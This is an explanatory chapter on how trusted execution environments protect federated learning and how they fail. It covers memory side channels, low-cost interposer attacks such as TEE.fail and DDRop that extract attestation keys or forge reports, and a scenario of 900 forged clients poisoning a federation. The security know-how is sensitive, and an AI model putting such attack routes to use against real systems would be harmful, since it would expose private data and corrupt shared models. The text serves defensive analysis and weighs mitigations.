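A TEE can be broken in several ways, each with different consequences for a federation. Data can leak through a side channel, an indirect sign of what a program is doing, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. An attacker can also make the protected program do something its code doesn't specify, or steal the key that signs attestation reports.

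| What goes wrong | Privacy | Poisoning | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | An attacker at the server can read model updates or uploaded training data | No direct effect | A client can copy a global model that its TEE was supposed to hide |
| Altered execution | The program can reveal data or leave out the noise for differential privacy | A client can change its update and still pass attestation | A client can skip the training and still pass attestation |
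| Stolen attestation key | A fake server can pass attestation and collect updates | An attacker can send any numbers as an apparently attested client | A client can sign for training that it never did |

One failure can lead to another. For example, a leak may expose the attestation key, and altered execution can produce a false attestation report even if no one steals the key.

A TEE can leak data indirectly, through which parts of memory it uses. Suppose a keyboard model stores a row of 96 numbers for each word, at 4 bytes per number, and a phone sends only the numbers that changed. The server's TEE adds them to the rows for the words the phone's owner typed. The host's software can't read those rows, but it manages memory in pages of 4,096 bytes and can often tell which page a program is using. Each page holds the rows for about ten words, so the server's operator can narrow each typed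 word down to about ten candidates. The program can prevent this by accessing every row for every phone, which takes longer.

Encrypted memory can leak too. Server TEEs use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted value. Wilke's dissertation at the University of Lübeck showed that watching these values for changes reveals information about the data. Early versions of SGX had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel weakened the encryption to protect a terabyte.

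### Who can open the machine?

Dishonest clients are the hardest case for a TEE because they own the hardware. If the largest hospital's administrators wanted to cheat, they could open their server and work on it for a month without any other member knowing.

Chip makers generally don't promise to withstand physical attacks. Intel said in 2025 that its memory encryption does not protect against two such attacks, and it did not plan to give them a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It advised anyone who relies on a TEE to find out how well the machine's owner physically protects it, and noted that owners can use certificates to show which machines are theirs. This helps a hospital that is worried about strangers, but not the other nine hospitals if they suspect the owner.

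An attacker may be able to get physical access to a cloud server, even though it is usually in a guarded building and a customer who rents it can't open it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as possible routes.

The risk of a physical attack also depends on who owns the building that houses the server. The technology company in the hospital example rents its server from a cloud provider, so its staff would need help from inside the data centre to tamper with it. Google runs the Gboard system on its own servers, so phone owners depend on Google's physical security to protect their data from Google. According to Chuang and colleagues, makers design server TEEs on the assumption that the operator protects the machine, but many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator.

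### Attacks on current servers

Most recent physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. A passive interposer records the encrypted traffic, and an active one interferes with it. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Products | Access and cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access, under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
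| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access, under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access, under $1,000 | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation; on SEV-SNP, a program's signing keys |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Brief physical access, $159 | On TDX, other virtual machines' data and forged attestation |
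| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software, no added hardware | Access to protected memory and forged attestation |

The low prices matter because defenders of TEEs had often argued that such attacks need expensive laboratory equipment. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a setup that can monitor memory traffic, but they built theirs from second-hand equipment with tweezers and simple soldering irons. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, was just as cheap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took no more than 45 minutes.

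TEE.fail is the most damaging of these attacks for attestation. SGX and TDX attestation both depend on a single Intel-signed enclave, and Chuang and colleagues extracted its key from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign any SGX or TDX report without using a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with evidence from a different computer while running the work on an unprotected machine. A hospital could use the same weakness to appear to train on a confidential GPU while running altered code elsewhere.

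On AMD's SEV-SNP, researchers extracted signing keys from a widely used cryptography library inside a confidential virtual machine. The library's code was "constant-time", meaning that its running time doesn't depend on the key, but this common precaution against side channels didn't prevent the attack. In the FLARE design described earlier, which uses AMD servers, a comparable leak could expose the private key that a hospital uses to identify itself.

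The active attacks exploit a different gap. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, notes that Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for a related attack by the same team in 2024. Battering RAM succeeded anyway because the weakness is in the hardware design. It doesn't work on DDR5, but DDRop does. DDRop makes the processor read old data as current, since these TEEs can check that memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier ones could only read data.

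Intel had suggested a stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In their work on DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this setting would stop attackers from tampering with somebody else's virtual machine, but not from forging the measurement of their own. The setting would therefore help hospitals protect their updates on a cloud server, but it would not stop a dishonest hospital from running altered training code on its own machine and presenting it as the approved program. This forgery doesn't require a stolen key, because Intel's own firmware signs the false measurement.

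Some attacks need only software. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed that a malicious host can make AMD's security processor set up its protections incorrectly while reporting success. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) describe another way to misdirect the same processor. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) altered the execution of a protected program and concluded that SEV-SNP cannot guarantee integrity while a processor core is allowed to run two tasks at once (simultaneous multithreading).

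The software around a TEE can also undermine it, even when the hardware is sound. WhatsApp uses TEEs to run AI features on private messages, and Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that compromised the system's privacy. Meta fixed them before launch. Trail of Bits warns that any input left out of the measurement can become a vulnerability, and this also applies to the unencrypted settings disk in a hospital's FLARE machine.

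### What an attacker can do with one stolen key

Suppose an attacker has extracted the attestation key from one Intel server, and a federation admits anyone who presents a valid report. The attacker writes 900 reports, each with the approved measurement and a fresh nonce from the verifier, and signs them with the key. None of the 900 clients has run the approved code, and all of them could be one program on a laptop. Like the 900 Sybils in the earlier example, they would outweigh 100 honest clients even with a norm limit.

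The federation can reduce this risk by allowing only one client per machine, which a verifier can enforce because Intel's certificates distinguish one machine from another. The stolen key then works for only one fake client, and the attacker would need keys from 900 machines to run 900 fake clients again.

The ten hospitals also require a certificate from each member, so a stranger with a stolen key can't join. But a dishonest member already has a certificate and can open its own server. In round 37, it could make up an update, hash it and sign a false record that 600 steps on its 30,000 X-rays produced it. The record would pass an audit of signed training records such as VerifiableFL's, because the hospital can choose hashes that link up correctly. Signing takes milliseconds, so a free-rider would avoid almost all the computing.

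### Leaked keys on phones

Phones have a similar problem on a larger scale. Many older Android phones share an attestation key with about 100,000 others, so that the key can't identify one owner. People have extracted some of these keys and circulated them online, usually to help modified phones pass Google's checks.

A federation can't reliably detect fake phones by counting how many phones use the same key, because 500 honest phones may legitimately share one. Revoking that key would exclude both the fake phones and the honest ones in the batch. Newer Android phones avoid much of this difficulty because each has its own keys, with short-lived certificates that Google renews over the internet. If one phone is compromised, Google can stop renewing its certificate.

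Leaked keys also weaken the economic argument for app attestation. An attacker who finds a working key online doesn't have to buy real phones, so fake clients would cost almost nothing until Google revoked the key.

### Patches and revocation

Chipmakers' responses depend on whether an attack needs physical access. AMD assigned Fabricked a CVE and issued firmware updates for three generations of processors. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position for newer Xeon processors. Both companies also consider DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and a simple software patch could not fix it.

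A patch protects a federation only if the verifier requires it. The hospitals would have to set a minimum firmware version, because a dishonest hospital would want to keep running vulnerable firmware. AMD ties each chip's signing key to its firmware version, so a machine with old firmware should not be able to pass as an updated one. SEV-SNP reports also show whether multithreading is on, so the hospitals could reject machines with it enabled.

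Chip makers usually respond to a stolen key by revoking it, but they have to learn about the theft first. A dishonest hospital won't report itself, and KU Leuven says an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. Even public flaws can take a long time to affect attestation. After researchers disclosed two weaknesses in SGX in 2022, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. An attacker could influence many complete models in that time.

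A stolen key also casts doubt on old evidence, because its holder can sign false records for past rounds. A public log can limit this damage. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes logs that keep attestation certificates so that auditors can later check what ran on a particular day. If the hospitals logged every training record as they produced it, records from before the theft would remain credible, and an attacker couldn't add new ones with old dates.

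### Keeping secrets out of software

Attestation often depends on secrets in memory that attackers can observe. With SGX, for example, the attestation key is inside an enclave, and an attacker who can read the enclave's memory can steal it. Guo, Paverd and colleagues designed VerifiableFL to avoid this. They call its protected environments *exclaves* because these guarantee only that a computation ran correctly, without hiding anything.

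An exclave's software never holds a secret. The attestation key stays in dedicated hardware, such as a security co-processor, which signs each record on request. The design also doesn't rely on encrypted connections to prove where an update came from. Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker who could read everything in an exclave's memory still couldn't forge a record.

The TEE.fail results support keeping attestation keys out of ordinary encrypted memory. On Intel machines, where software used the attestation key in such memory, the researchers extracted it. On AMD machines, where the attestation key belongs to the security processor, they report stealing only keys that programs had created inside a virtual machine.

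But exclaves, which keep secrets out of memory, wouldn't stop Fabricked or DDRop, because both can produce false reports without a stolen secret. Exclaves also don't protect privacy, because an attacker who can read a server's memory can read the hospitals' updates even if the attestation key is safe.

### Protection that survives a break

Splitting each update between several TEEs can help protect privacy. Suppose a hospital's update is 1.5. It chooses a random number, say 50, and sends 50 to one TEE and −48.5 to another. The other hospitals do the same with their own numbers. Each TEE releases only the sum of what it receives, and the two sums add up to the total of all the updates. An attacker has to break both TEEs to learn the 1.5. As with secure aggregation, neither TEE has a complete update, so running Krum or trimmed mean would require extra cryptography.

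Using one Intel and one AMD machine for the TEEs would help against Fabricked, which affects only AMD. It would help less against TEE.fail and DDRop, which affect both makers, so the machines should also be in buildings that belong to different organisations.

Differential privacy can also survive a break, depending on who adds the noise. If the server's TEE adds it, as in Gboard, an attacker who can read the TEE's memory gets the data without noise. If 6,500 phones each add a small share, each update has only about 1/81 of the intended noise, which gives very little protection against an attacker who reads the updates individually.

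The ten hospitals could use a safer arrangement, in which each hospital adds enough noise to protect its own patients before it sends anything. An attacker at the server can't remove that noise. The total noise is about 3.2 times ($\sqrt{10}$) what a TEE would have added, which will reduce accuracy, but the loss may be acceptable.

Robust aggregation can limit the damage from a client with broken hardware, provided the client isn't the one enforcing the limit. If a hospital's own program caps the size of its update before masking it, a hospital that can alter execution could skip the cap, and the mask would hide this from the server. Instead, a TEE at the server could check each update's size, or the hospital could attach a zero-knowledge proof that its update is within the limit, as in ACORN. Both checks would work even if the hospital fully controlled its own machine.

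### Should a federation rely on TEEs at all?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, is sceptical of relying on TEEs to protect private messages sent to a company's server for AI processing. In its September 2026 article *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski find it less worrying when the processing happens entirely on the user's device. dkg goes further in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, calling the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially against a company as powerful as Meta.

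Supporters of TEEs argue that the alternatives are often worse. A cloud server usually needs unencrypted data to do anything useful, and cryptographic methods that avoid this require a lot of computation. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* points out that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, so an operator who wants to read the data has to defeat another company's protections. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the reasons for using TEEs compelling but acknowledges complaints about side channels and the need to trust chip makers.

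Much of this disagreement depends on what the TEE replaces. End-to-end encryption already keeps a messaging company from reading messages, so sending them to a TEE on its servers creates a new risk. The ten hospitals already send their updates to a company's server, where its staff could read them. With a TEE, the staff would need an unpatched flaw or someone with a circuit board inside the cloud provider's data centre to read them. Gboard is closer to the messaging case, because raw data now leave the phone.

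The hospitals therefore have good reason to put a TEE at the server, as long as they keep their other protections. Client TEEs also help against an intruder who breaks into a hospital's network remotely and has no physical access to its servers. But they offer only weak protection against a dishonest hospital, whose staff can open the machine.
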